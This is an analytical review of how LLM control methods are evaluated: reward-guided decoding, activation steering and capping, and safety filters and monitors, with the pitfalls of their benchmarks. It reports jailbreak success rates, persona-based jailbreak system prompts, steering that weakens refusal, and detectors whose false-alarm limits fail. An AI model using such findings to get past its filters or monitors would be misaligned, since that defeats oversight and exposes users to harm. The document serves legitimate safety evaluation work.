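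A more serious problem is that guidance increases both the quality of the replies and the amount by which the reward model overrates them. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 16 scores will be about 2.5 points above the average. Quality and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the chosen reply is only about 1.25 points better than a typical one. The gain would be 2.5 points if measured with the guiding reward model, but 1.25 if measured with a scorer whose errors are unrelated. Greedy decoding's scores aren't inflated this way because it doesn't use the reward model.

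Li and colleagues also scored methods mainly with the guiding reward model, but they published enough other results to show how this choice affects the comparison. The table gives their figures for Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF. The second reward model is the one Khanov and colleagues had trained for LLaMA-7B.

| Decoding method | Guiding reward model | Second reward model | GPT-4, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
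| No guidance | 5.05 | 6.05 | 7.05 |
| Best-of-N | 7.61 | – | 7.45 |
| ARGS | 8.85 | 2.05 | 7.57 |
| CARDS | 12.49 | 6.14 | 7.65 |

CARDS scores by far the highest on the reward model that guides decoding. On the second reward model, it scores almost the same as decoding without guidance, and GPT-4 rates it 0.08 points above ARGS. ARGS gains 3.8 points on the guiding reward model but loses 4 on the second.

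Li and colleagues caution that scores from a different reward model may not be informative, because reward models encode slightly different preferences. That caution is reasonable here because ARGS improved Mistral's replies in GPT-4's evaluation, so the second reward model's lower scores may be wrong. When the team reversed the roles and rated LLaMA's replies with Mistral's reward model, ARGS scored 2.94, compared with 1.58 without guidance. The methods still ranked differently under the two reward models. RAIN, in which the language model evaluates its own unfinished text, scored lowest of the six decoding methods tested on LLaMA under the guiding reward model, but highest of those the other one rated.

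CARDS also has a setting that roughly determines how high its reward will go. Li and colleagues say they set this target slightly above ARGS's score to make sure CARDS would score higher. This is a legitimate way to tune a method if the developer wants high reward, but it means that CARDS's higher reward is not evidence that its replies are better.

### What the other metrics miss

Khanov and colleagues measured the diversity of a reply by dividing the number of distinct word sequences by the total number, for sequences of two, three and four words, and multiplying the three ratios. ARGS scored 0.67, compared with 0.62 for greedy decoding. Top-k sampling reached 0.78 without any reward model, so ARGS mainly reduced the repetition that greedy decoding produces. A string of random words would get a perfect score, because the measure detects only repetition. The definition of diversity also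 varies between papers. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) uses only two-word sequences and counts them across all replies together. *LLMdoctor* gives the diversity of its full model as 0.47 in one analysis and 0.88 in another, both on HH-RLHF.

*ARGS* measures coherence as the similarity between numerical representations of the prompt and the reply. This score fell slightly, from 0.544 to 0.526. A reply that repeats the user's question and a detailed answer to a dangerous request would both score well, because both stay on the subject. Quamar and colleagues also report perplexity, which is low when another language model assigns the text high probability, so fluent but useless replies do well on it.

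A judge's win rate is closer to what users care about, but it combines several qualities in one number. Khanov and colleagues told the judge to assess helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail together, and Xu and colleagues reused their instructions. A method's longer answers to harmless questions could therefore raise its win rate enough to hide a failure to refuse dangerous ones. ARGS answered the question about winter gloves by recommending leather and then writing seven sentences in a row that began "They are also". This answer is more useful than the greedy reply, but a judge told to value detail may also reward padding.

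In safety tests by Li and colleagues, reward-guided decoding improved the ratings of replies, but both models tested still complied with most harmful requests. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4 rated LLaMA-7B's replies 5.26 on average without guidance, 5.82 with ARGS and 6.28 with CARDS. The team then gave the model 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench test set. Attacks succeeded in every case without guidance, in 96% of cases with ARGS and in 93% with CARDS. On 200 harmful requests from another dataset, ARGS raised Mistral's failure rate from 85% to 90%.

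An evaluation can also leave out the conversation history. Li and colleagues told GPT-4 to judge only the reply and disregard any earlier exchanges in the prompt. HH-RLHF prompts often contain several turns, and a judge following that instruction shouldn't penalise a reply for asking something the user has already answered. In one of Khanov and colleagues' examples, a user lists the kinds of job they are applying for, and the greedy reply asks what kind of work they would like to do.

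Win rates also depend on the opponent. On AlpacaEval 2, GenARM beat best-of-16 in direct comparisons, but best-of-16 did better than GenARM when each was compared with GPT-4 and the scores were adjusted for length. Xu and colleagues attribute this reversal to the adjustment, which favoured best-of-16 because its replies were much shorter than GPT-4's.

### Making the results comparable

The scorer should be a model that the method did not use for guidance. A judge such as GPT-4 qualifies for all the methods here, since none of them were guided by it. A second reward model is cheaper, but the Mistral results show that its scores need checking too. The most informative report would give scores from the guiding model and a separate reward model, along with a judge's ratings, so that readers can see whether all three rise together.

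An equal amount of computation is hard to define because the methods divide their work differently between the language model and the reward model. For a reply of 128 tokens, Li and colleagues count 2,560 runs of the language model and 20 of the reward model for best-of-20, 128 and 5,120 for ARGS, and about 833 and 39 for CARDS. Best-of-20 and ARGS took almost the same time, at 235 and 239 minutes per 100 replies, while CARDS took 76.

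Xu and colleagues found the opposite order, with their version of ARGS taking 7.7 seconds per reply and CARDS taking 87. Li and colleagues' figures work out to 143 seconds for ARGS and 45 for CARDS. One reason for the discrepancy is that Li and colleagues had ARGS consider 40 candidate tokens at each step, while Xu and colleagues used only 10. Khanov and colleagues had found little difference in quality between the two settings, so using 40 makes ARGS look needlessly slow. The setting can explain at most a fourfold difference, and the rest probably comes from the software, such as whether it reuses earlier calculations when scoring the next token.

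Quamar and colleagues made a more even comparison by giving their method, AdaSearch, the same sampling budget as best-of-30. AdaSearch writes a reply in blocks and keeps the best of several candidates for each block, with more candidates for early blocks than for later ones. They compared both methods with unguided replies to 300 HH-RLHF prompts, using GPT-4.1 as the judge. AdaSearch had the higher win rate on all eight models, by 1.3 to 11.6 percentage points. However, it calls the reward model more often because it scores every block. The extra computation is minor with the small reward model used in this experiment, but with a 7B reward model the overall budgets would no longer be equal.

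Baselines should be tuned as carefully as the new method. Xu and colleagues ran ARGS on HH-RLHF with its default weight of 1.5. On AlpacaEval 2, where replies are longer, that weight produced gibberish, so they lowered it to 0.4, the largest value that didn't. They chose this value to avoid gibberish rather than to get the best replies, so a better setting may exist. Shen and colleagues varied two of LLMdoctor's own settings on the HH-RLHF test set, and the best values gave the 61.0% score against DPO that they report as their main result. If seven settings were equally good and their errors were independent, keeping the highest score would add up to 4 points by luck. The gain would be smaller when all seven use the same prompts. This could explain part, but not all, of the 11-point lead over an even score. Developers should choose settings on validation prompts and run the test set once.

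Using the same fixed prompts would remove another source of doubt. Each team describes its 300 prompts as a random selection, and two random selections can differ in difficulty. Even "the HH-RLHF test set" is ambiguous, because Khanov and colleagues used a repackaged version with 112,000 training examples and 12,500 test examples, while Anthropic's files have about 161,000 and 8,550. Unless the repackaged version keeps the original split, the data used to train a reward model on one version could include test prompts from the other. Publishing the prompt identifiers and replies would let later researchers add a method or a judge without repeating the whole experiment.

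Khanov and colleagues defend their choice of dataset by arguing that standard benchmarks make it easier to compare methods directly, and the results support them. ARGS won or tied 64% of its comparisons with greedy decoding but scored only 27% against DPO. The base model and the source of the prompts were the same, so the gap suggests that greedy decoding was a weak opponent. This gap and the contradictory timings would both be hard to interpret if each team had used private prompts and models. HH-RLHF's noisy labels matter less for this purpose, because the judges compare new replies and never see which recorded reply a worker preferred.

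Comparing methods on one shared dataset can't establish whether their ranking holds elsewhere. In the LLaMA experiments, the base model, the reward models and the test prompts all come from HH-RLHF. This setup favours guidance learned from that dataset's labels. Li and colleagues also tested CARDS on prompts from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 rated Mistral's replies 7.30, compared with 7.66 on HH-RLHF. Without a score for unguided replies to the same prompts, the drop could mean that the guidance worked less well or that the prompts were harder. An easy way to find out would be to run the released models on a few hundred WildChat prompts, with and without each method.

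## Comparing activation steering with system prompts

Activation steering has no default conversation dataset comparable to HH-RLHF. Researchers use real conversations for other purposes, and mostly test steering on prompts written to bring out one behaviour or on questions from standard benchmarks. In these tests, an instruction in the prompt usually works better than a simple steering vector, although a 2026 method has closed much of the gap. There is much less evidence on how steering or prompting affects ordinary conversations.

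### Making and adding a steering vector

Let h be the list of activations for one token at a chosen layer. The usual steering vector is the difference between two averages of h over example replies:

v = mean(h with the behaviour) − mean(h without it).

During generation, the software replaces a token's activation h, a list of thousands of numbers, with h + αv, where the coefficient α sets the strength. Suppose each list had only two numbers. If sycophantic replies averaged (3, 1) and other replies averaged (1, 1), v would be their difference, (2, 0). With α = −0.5, an activation of (2.5, 4) would become (1.5, 4).

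The subtraction cancels what the two groups of replies have in common and keeps every difference between them. If the sycophantic replies were also longer, v would represent length as well as sycophancy. An early study, *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* by Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), tested 40 sets of mostly model-written multiple-choice questions on two chat models. For several behaviours, steering pushed the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. Its effect often depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, although the researchers had randomised the labels. Averaging over all questions would have hidden both problems.

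The same α can also be weak in one model and destructive in another. A vector of length 10 is a large change to activations of length 50 and a tiny one to activations of length 5,000. Lu and colleagues therefore measured the average length of the activations at the chosen layer on LMSYS-Chat-1M and set the strength relative to it.

### Activation capping

Plain steering changes every token it is applied to, whether or not the model was about to misbehave. Capping changes only tokens that fall short of a threshold τ:

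h := h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0).

Here v has length 1, and h·v measures how far h extends in the direction of v. If τ is 3 and h·v is 1, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises h·v to 3. If h·v is 4, the minimum is 0 and h doesn't change.

Lu and colleagues used what they call the Assistant Axis as v. They had each model answer the same questions both as its usual self and in character as up to 275 roles, such as a ghost or a jester. They then subtracted the average activations of the role-playing replies from the average activations of the usual replies. Raising h·v should therefore keep the model closer to its normal manner.

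They tested capping on 1,100 jailbreaks, each with a system prompt that gave the model a character likely to help with a harmful request. Without capping, the three models in the study gave harmful replies to between 65.3% and 88.5% of these jailbreaks, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% when they received only the harmful question. The best capping settings for Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B cut harmful replies by nearly 60%, so a model that complied with 80% of the jailbreaks would still comply with about 32%. These settings caused no overall loss on benchmarks of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

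The researchers chose the layers and the threshold by comparing results on these same evaluations, so the gain on new prompts may be smaller. The threshold was also close to the average for the model's normal replies. If those replies are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the threshold, and capping changes them too. Ordinary conversations would be the natural place to look for the effects.

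The tests compared capped models with uncapped ones, so they can't show whether a protective instruction would have worked as well. However, the attacker had already taken over the system prompt in these tests, which makes a control that acts outside the text attractive.

### Real conversations used for calibration and screening

Lu and colleagues also used 18,777 assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M to check whether the directions they had found through role-play matter in ordinary chat. The main directions accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in the models' activations on these replies. Most of the remaining variation probably reflects the content and grammar of the text. This measurement and the scaling of the steering strength describe the models' normal activations, so they don't test whether steering gives LMSYS users better replies.

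Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) used the same dataset more extensively, but to screen training data. The researchers built vectors for traits such as sycophancy and hallucination, and used them to estimate how much each LMSYS sample would strengthen a trait in a model trained on it. They then trained models on high-scoring, low-scoring or randomly chosen samples. Models trained on the high-scoring samples showed more of the trait, even after a language model had removed the samples that openly displayed it. For example, some requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy.

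In a separate test of steering, Anthropic trained models on data designed to give them bad traits, then subtracted the vectors for those traits during generation. This reduced the traits but could also lower scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

A vector's success at detecting a concept in text is weak evidence that it can control a model. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested mean-difference vectors on both tasks. They were among the best methods for detection, with an average score of 0.942, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. A language model asked to rate the texts scored 0.929. At making a model express the concept, the same kind of vector scored 0.239 out of 2, while prompting scored 0.894.

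A tester could still use screening to find useful prompts, by picking the LMSYS messages that most strongly activate a sycophancy vector. But if the tester then steers with that vector, the comparison will be biased towards steering over a system prompt, because the test set contains the cases the vector detects. The tester should use a language model or a second vector to pick the prompts instead.

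### How prompting and steering rank on benchmarks

AxBench covers 500 concepts, which Wu and colleagues took from a list of features that other researchers had found inside Gemma 2 models. A language model wrote the training examples. For each concept, the test used ten instructions from AlpacaEval, and a judge rated the replies for the concept, the instruction and fluency, the same three ratings that Yang and colleagues use. Wu and colleagues tried each steering method at 14 strengths on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five.

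The benchmark's task is unusual for a chatbot. In an example from *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), the steering prompt asks for references to programming constructs and the user asks how to make a cake. To score well, the reply must explain how to make the cake and mention programming. The benchmark puts the steering prompt directly before the user's request, so it tests prompting in general rather than system prompts specifically.

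Choosing among 14 strengths with only five instructions is unreliable and may have lowered the steering methods' scores, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.894 to 0.239. Prompting also improved more than most steering methods did from the 2-billion-parameter model to the 9-billion-parameter one.

Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) tried to close the gap in *Steer Like the LLM* by copying what a prompt does inside the model. They had a model process the same reply with and without a steering instruction and subtracted the activations. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector everywhere. Their method learns when to intervene:

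h := h + α · max(0, h·w + b) · z.

Training sets the direction z, along with w and b, which determine how much steering each token's activation gets. If h·w + b is −2, the activation doesn't change, and if it is 3, the formula adds 3αz. The best version steers at every layer and trains on replies that a prompt had successfully steered. The table gives scores out of 2 on the AxBench concepts for layer 20.

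| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference steering | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1, the best steering method in the original AxBench tests | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Steering trained to imitate prompting | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On the smaller model, the gain over prompting came with noticeably less relevant replies. Heyman and Vandeputte also tested personality traits, using questions generated for each trait and comparing the control methods at equal coherence. Steering beat prompting by about one point out of 100 on two Llama models and by 12 points on Qwen 2.5 7B.

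Prompting did better on format instructions from IFEval, a benchmark whose answers a program can check. A version of the new method trained for this task scored about the same as prompting on three models but far lower on Gemma 2 9B, at 71.9% against 85.7%. This is partly because some instructions contain a number, such as "Include two sections", which a single vector for "sections" can't express. Adding a learned vector to the prompt raised accuracy by 7 to 24 points on the four models but lowered coherence by up to 6 points. Developers may therefore get more from combining the two than from choosing one. They would still need a prompt that works, since the vector is trained on that prompt's results.

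### Where steering fails

The behaviour a developer wants to change makes a large difference. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared mean-difference steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored how strongly the replies showed each behaviour, out of 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
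| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Social types, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a steering vector can strengthen a tendency but can't supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model use what it has learned about her. They also found no useful relationship between how well steering worked and the distance between the two groups of examples used to build a vector (r = −0.045), so developers have to test vectors rather than select them by that distance.

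The steered replies were worse than their personality-trait scores suggest. Their average relevance to the user's question was 44.0 out of 100, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages cover all trials, with steering coefficients from 1 to 20, so a well-chosen coefficient would probably harm the replies less. As the coefficient increased, the target behaviour grew stronger up to a moderate value and then weakened, while relevance and coherence fell throughout.

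Both this study and the personality tests by Heyman and Vandeputte mostly measured whether steering could produce a behaviour. The behaviours included sycophancy and hallucination, which developers usually want to reduce. Success at producing a behaviour doesn't guarantee success at reducing it, and a model that rarely misbehaves has little misbehaviour to reduce.

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) built *STEERINGSAFETY*, a benchmark formerly called SteeringControl, using prompts from 17 existing datasets. They tested whether five steering methods could reduce hallucination, reduce bias or increase compliance with harmful requests in three small models. Compliance was the easiest to change. Even the successful methods were less than 20% effective at reducing bias, perhaps because the models already did well. No method did much to reduce invented facts in Gemma 2 2B or Qwen 2.5 7B, but two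 methods improved accuracy by 50% in Llama 3.1 8B. The main comparison is between steering methods, so it doesn't show whether a prompt would have done better.

The benchmark's main contribution is its measurement of side effects. Siu and colleagues record the change d in the score on each of the n datasets that the control was not meant to affect, and calculate

entanglement = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + dₙ²) / n).

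Score changes of 0, 0 and −10 points have a root mean square of √(100/3), or about 5.8, and so do changes of 0, 0 and +10. The measure shows how much a control changes a model's scores but not whether the change is harmful, so testers also need the individual scores.

Steering had the largest effect on social behaviours such as sycophancy and on moral and political judgements. Steering against one kind of hallucination made Gemma's answers lean further left and Llama's further right. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so the knowledge and mathematics tests that researchers often use to show that steering is harmless may miss most of its side effects. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that moving a relationship-seeking vector from its lowest to its highest setting raised average sycophancy from 36.9% to 88.6%.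 The researchers then steered models in trials with live participants.

### Real opening messages in a test of style

*Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* by Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) comes closest to testing control on real prompts. They asked whether telling an assistant to be friendly also changes how professional, helpful or curious it seems. They chose 13 styles from a survey of 125 papers on conversational agents and tested them on eight models.

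The team took opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, for practical requests, and from DailyDialog, a collection of everyday conversations between people. They picked ten topics in each dataset and sampled 90 messages per topic, using ten to find side effects and 80 to test remedies. Every model answered with a neutral system prompt that named the topic, and again with a style instruction such as "Please be friendly" added. To keep length from influencing the judge, the team measured the average length of five neutral replies to each message, then asked for that length in all later replies.

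GPT-OSS-120B judged whether a styled reply or a neutral one showed a given style more strongly. A 50% win rate for the styled replies means no effect. On DailyDialog messages, Llama 3.1 8B's friendly replies won only 37.6% of 500 comparisons on professionalism. The comparisons aren't fully independent, because they used five replies to each of 100 messages. But even if all five replies to a message always got the same verdict, the standard error would be 5 points, and the 12.4-point drop would still be hard to explain by chance.

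Across all models and both datasets, asking for one style in the system prompt changed the rate of another by an average of 16.6 points. System prompts therefore have considerable side effects, and a study that measures side effects only for steering would make prompting look too good. The effects also depended on direction, since asking for helpfulness made replies to everyday messages more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing manner made them less helpful.

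For each model and dataset, Cho and colleagues then chose one side effect to repair. Their selection score favours large shifts in the opposite direction from what the similarity of the words would suggest. "Friendly" and "professional" are fairly close in meaning by the team's measure, so a drop in professionalism when a model is made friendlier ranks high. This method finds surprising side effects, but users may not mind them, and other side effects may matter more.

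The prompting fix extended the instruction to "Please be friendly but professional". For steering, the team kept the original instruction and added a mean-difference vector for professionalism at one layer. They also fine-tuned models on replies to the longer instruction, either by imitation or with DPO. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, in the style the developer asked for and in the style that needed repair. Positive numbers in the second column mean repair.

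| Remedy | Requested style | Style needing repair | Repair passed 50% | Requested style lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −13.5 | +28.5 | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 |
| Steering | −21.9 | +19.2 | 6 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Imitation | −22.1 | +26.6 | 10 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| DPO | −26.9 | +29.8 | 6 of 12 | 7 of 12 |

The averages aren't directly comparable, because prompting covers eight models and the other remedies cover only the six with public weights. But even if prompting succeeded in all four cases that steering couldn't cover, it must have succeeded in at least 10 of the 12 cases they share, while steering succeeded in 6. Prompting also lost the requested style in at most 2 of those 12 cases, while steering lost it in 5. The difference in models therefore can't explain prompting's lead on these counts, though 12 cases are few and steering did better in some of them. For example, when Llama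 3.1 8B was told to be professional on LMSYS requests, prompting raised its friendliness from 45% to 59%, and steering raised it to 69%.

The result applies to a simple vector at a single layer. Heyman and Vandeputte's method, which acts at every layer, might do better.

Real messages gave this study a wider range of requests than a researcher would probably invent. But because it used 90 messages from every topic, a rare topic counts as much as a common one, and the averages don't represent LMSYS traffic. A tester could partly correct for this by weighting each topic's result by its share of the log. The study also used only the first message of each conversation and scored only style, so it can't show whether either control made answers less accurate or led the model to refuse.

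### False refusals caused by steering

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three models towards and away from power-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (the willingness to accept correction). They measured refusals on two sets of harmless requests, 100 ordinary instructions sampled from the Alpaca dataset and 250 XSTest prompts that a cautious model might mistake for dangerous ones.

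Most changes in the false refusal rate were small. On Alpaca, steering raised the rate by at most 2 percentage points. On XSTest, it changed the rate by at most 1.2 points for two Qwen models, but the changes for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from −5.6 to +6.1 points. Both extremes came from the corrigibility vector, applied with opposite signs.

The steering setting that reduced Llama's false refusals by 5.6 points also made jailbreaks succeed about 18 points more often, which suggests that steering had weakened refusal in general. A tester who used only harmless requests would have missed the rise in jailbreaks and counted the change as an improvement.

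Li and Kasneci were mainly trying to restore this lost safety, and treated false refusals as something to keep within limits. Their method removes one direction, r, from the steering vector:

v_new = v − (r·v) r.

Removing the component of the steering vector v that lies along a direction r gives a new vector, v_new. For example, if v is (3, 4) and r is (0, 1), v_new is (3, 0). An optimisation procedure searches for an r whose removal makes the steered model refuse harmful requests again. It penalises any r whose removal weakens the intended behaviour or makes the model refuse more harmless requests.

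For Qwen 2.5 7B, jailbreaks succeeded 24.5% of the time on average without steering, 35.0% with the original vectors and 15.7% with the corrected ones. For Llama, the figures were 1.5%, 12.5% and 2.3%. The correction reduced the largest rise in false refusals from 6.1 to 3.2 points, but in several other cases, mostly on XSTest, it led to slightly more false refusals than the original vector. In one experiment with Llama, removing the penalty for false refusals raised the refusal rate on harmless requests to 13 points above the rate without steering.

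These vectors target unusual traits, so the figures may not apply to steering against sycophancy or towards a friendlier tone. The study also doesn't compare the vectors with a system prompt. An instruction to be careful could easily cause more false refusals than any of these vectors.

### Written prompts or sampled conversations

Written prompts make the target behaviour common enough to measure. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, the lowest rate of harmful replies without a jailbreak was 0.5%, or about 6 in 1,100. A control that removed 60% of them would leave about 2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With a jailbreak that works 80% of the time, the same control would reduce harmful replies from 880 to about 350. Ordinary conversations contain fewer harmful requests, so a random sample of them would be very inefficient for testing capping.

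Researchers can also vary one thing at a time in a written prompt. They can ask the same question with and without an assigned character, or combine every question with every style, as *Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) does with 171 prompts and 14 requested behaviours. Some of these combinations are mismatches, such as an empathetic answer to a science question, that developers sometimes want but that a small sample of real conversations might not contain.

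Written prompts are a weak test because they often resemble the examples used to build the vector. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) built 36 vectors from prompts designed to bring out a style, then applied them to summarising and writing emails, where the intended traits became significantly weaker. Both tasks are everyday uses of a chatbot, so a vector that passes a test on written questions may do little for many real users.

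Side effects are harder still to anticipate, because testers can only write prompts for problems they have thought of. Few people would check whether a vector meant to reduce hallucination also changes a model's political opinions. A random sample of WildChat would include poems, code, translations and half-finished questions, and would show how often a control damages each. The sample could also help with tuning. Siu and colleagues rejected steering settings that changed a model's output too much on Alpaca instructions, and without this check the side effects often more than doubled. Their conditional version, which steers only when a prompt looks relevant, worked poorly for bias, probably because the bias questions resembled the Alpaca instructions on which the system had learned not to steer. Real conversations might better represent the requests a control should leave alone.

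A search found no studies from 2026 that steer a model on a random sample of WildChat or LMSYS-Chat-1M, though one may exist. The experiment would not be difficult with a public model. The tester could adjust the steering strength and the wording of a system prompt on written prompts until both reduce sycophancy by the same amount, then freeze them. Without this matching, the weaker control would appear to have fewer side effects simply because it does less. Each control would then answer the same thousand WildChat messages, with copied prompts removed, and a judge would compare the replies with those of the uncontrolled model for accuracy, relevance and unnecessary refusals.

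## Comparing filters: false alarms, rare harms and sample size

Developers have tested filters, unlike steering methods, on large random samples of ordinary conversations. Harmful requests are so rare that a filter with a tiny error rate can still block more harmless conversations than harmful ones, and a small test won't reveal this. Tests of any other control method have similar problems when failures are rare.

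### From a score to a block

A filter scores each conversation, and the system blocks those that score above a threshold. The detection rate is the share of harmful conversations that the filter blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless conversations that it blocks. Precision is the share of blocked conversations that are harmful. Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so comparing two filters' detection rates is fair only at the same false-alarm rate.

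Suppose 100,000 conversations include 100 harmful ones. A filter with a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5% would give roughly these results:

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless | 500 | 99,400 |

Of the 590 conversations flagged, 90 are harmful, a precision of about 15%. Catching all 100 harmful conversations would raise precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.05% would raise it to 64%. The same filter would have a precision above 99% on a benchmark with equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations, so precision on such a benchmark does not predict precision in use.

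A rate per message also differs from a rate per conversation. If a filter wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, it will interrupt 4.9% of harmless ten-message conversations.

### False alarms on ordinary traffic

Nearly all ordinary conversations are harmless, so a tester can estimate the false-alarm rate from a random sample without labelling it. In the example, the filter blocks 0.59% of all conversations. Even if every block were a mistake, the false-alarm rate would be 0.59%, close to the true 0.5%. The same sample is almost useless for measuring detection, because the filter missed only 10 harmful conversations among the 99,410 it allowed. A random thousand of the allowed conversations would contain 0.1 harmful ones on average. Testers therefore usually measure detection on a separate set of requests known to be harmful.

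Anthropic has published false-alarm measurements for several filters. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. A later version, which covered chemical weapons, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen conversations.

That increase amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* web page describes it as not statistically significant. A comparison of two separate samples would find no significant difference if the model alone refused about 1% of requests. But a filter can't undo a model's own refusal, so if both figures came from the same replies, the filter caused all 19 extra refusals and the increase is real. In other traffic, the increase could be roughly 0.2 to 0.55 points.

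Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report a refusal rate of 0.05% for the successor. They ran it for a month from December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which scores live traffic without acting on the scores. Its first stage flagged about 5.5% of traffic, but those flags only triggered a second check, so they would use computing time without interrupting users. Even a 0.05% refusal rate would mean 1.25 million refusals a day on a service handling 2.5 billion daily messages, the figure that *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) cites for ChatGPT.

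The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% probably overstates what the new design achieved. A system that Cunningham and colleagues built on the older design refused only 0.073% of production traffic, though it covered a wider range of weapons than the one in the 2025 measurement and had a different threshold. The 2025 figure also counts conversations, while the 2026 figure counts queries.

In the 2026 tests, WildChat gave the right order of magnitude for refusal rates on private traffic but did not reveal an almost twofold difference between two systems. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of both systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat. On production traffic, the system with the older design refused 0.073%, and the one that reads each reply together with the user's message refused 0.038%. The systems guarded different Claude models, which may explain part of the difference.

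### Where the threshold comes from

Developers usually choose a threshold by setting a limit on false alarms and scoring a calibration set of harmless prompts. With 200 prompts and a limit of 5%, they set the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. The filter will stay within this limit in use only if users' harmless prompts get similar scores.

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a false-alarm limit set on one dataset holds on others. They used four detectors that look for signs of a jailbreak inside the model and a fifth that examines only the text. They set the thresholds on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to limit false alarms to 5%. On harmless prompts from real users in the ToxicChat dataset, the MTK detector raised false alarms at rates of 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model it was monitoring. On WildChat, 19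 of the 20 combinations of detector and model exceeded the limit.

Even with a calibration set of only 200 prompts, chance would seldom push the false-alarm rate above about 9%. The source of the prompts mattered more than their number, since equally small calibration sets from ToxicChat gave MTK fewer false alarms. With the full ToxicChat calibration set, MTK's rate on other ToxicChat prompts was between 3.2% and 5.4%. An automatic process had labelled the WildChat prompts as harmless, so some of the alarms may have been correct. However, removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording changed the rate little.

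Sharma and colleagues used WildChat to set their filters' thresholds. They let the filters add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-alarm rate on multi-turn queries, and accepted a rate of up to 5% on single-turn ones. Developers who tune thresholds this way choose the false-alarm rate on the calibration conversations, so they need different conversations to test the filters.

According to *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a calibration set needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to give 95% confidence that a threshold keeps false alarms below 5%. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of seeing no false alarm in 59 cases would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. By the same calculation, a limit of 0.1% needs 2,995 cases. Even with enough cases, the limit may not hold if the test data differs from the calibration data. In one of the paper's tests, a threshold meant to limit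 false alarms to 10% flagged 14 of 75 harmless cases, or 18.67%.

Two filters held to the same false-alarm limit may raise different numbers of false alarms. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), a limit of 1% allowed 38 false alarms among 3,846 harmless sessions. One method raised all 38, but a classifier that used the Kimi K3 model raised only 23. This classifier gives whole-number scores, so many sessions tie, and lowering the threshold by one point can add a group of false alarms at once. Comparing detection rates at this limit would put the Kimi classifier at a disadvantage.

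### Harmless subjects that filters block

A low overall false-alarm rate can hide a high rate for a particular group. Sharma and colleagues tested chemical-weapons filters that wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. They attribute the difference to the classifiers' limited understanding of technical material, and found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. A chemist might find the assistant unusable, but if one conversation in a thousand contained an expert chemistry question, these errors would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall false-alarm rate.

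The figure for real chemistry conversations fell between these extremes. Sharma and colleagues used a model to find chemistry conversations in WildChat and sampled 1,000 of them. Claude refused 3.6% without any filter, and the filters blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The model that selected the conversations checked only whether they were about chemistry, so some of these blocks may have been correct.

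Testers can choose a subject like chemistry in advance because they expect false alarms there. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found less predictable ones by starting with the conversations themselves. Clio is an Anthropic tool that uses a language model to summarise conversations and group them by topic. For each group, the team compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged the conversations with how concerning Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated them on a scale from 1 to 5. The two measures generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71 across groups.

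Groups with many flags but low concern were likely false alarms. They included requests for help with CVs, job applications and choosing a profile picture, and programming questions that touched on security. The classifiers also flagged combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons, which list weapons, attacks and damage. Tamkin and colleagues suggest that CVs were flagged because they contain personal details, which are also common in attempts to track or target someone.

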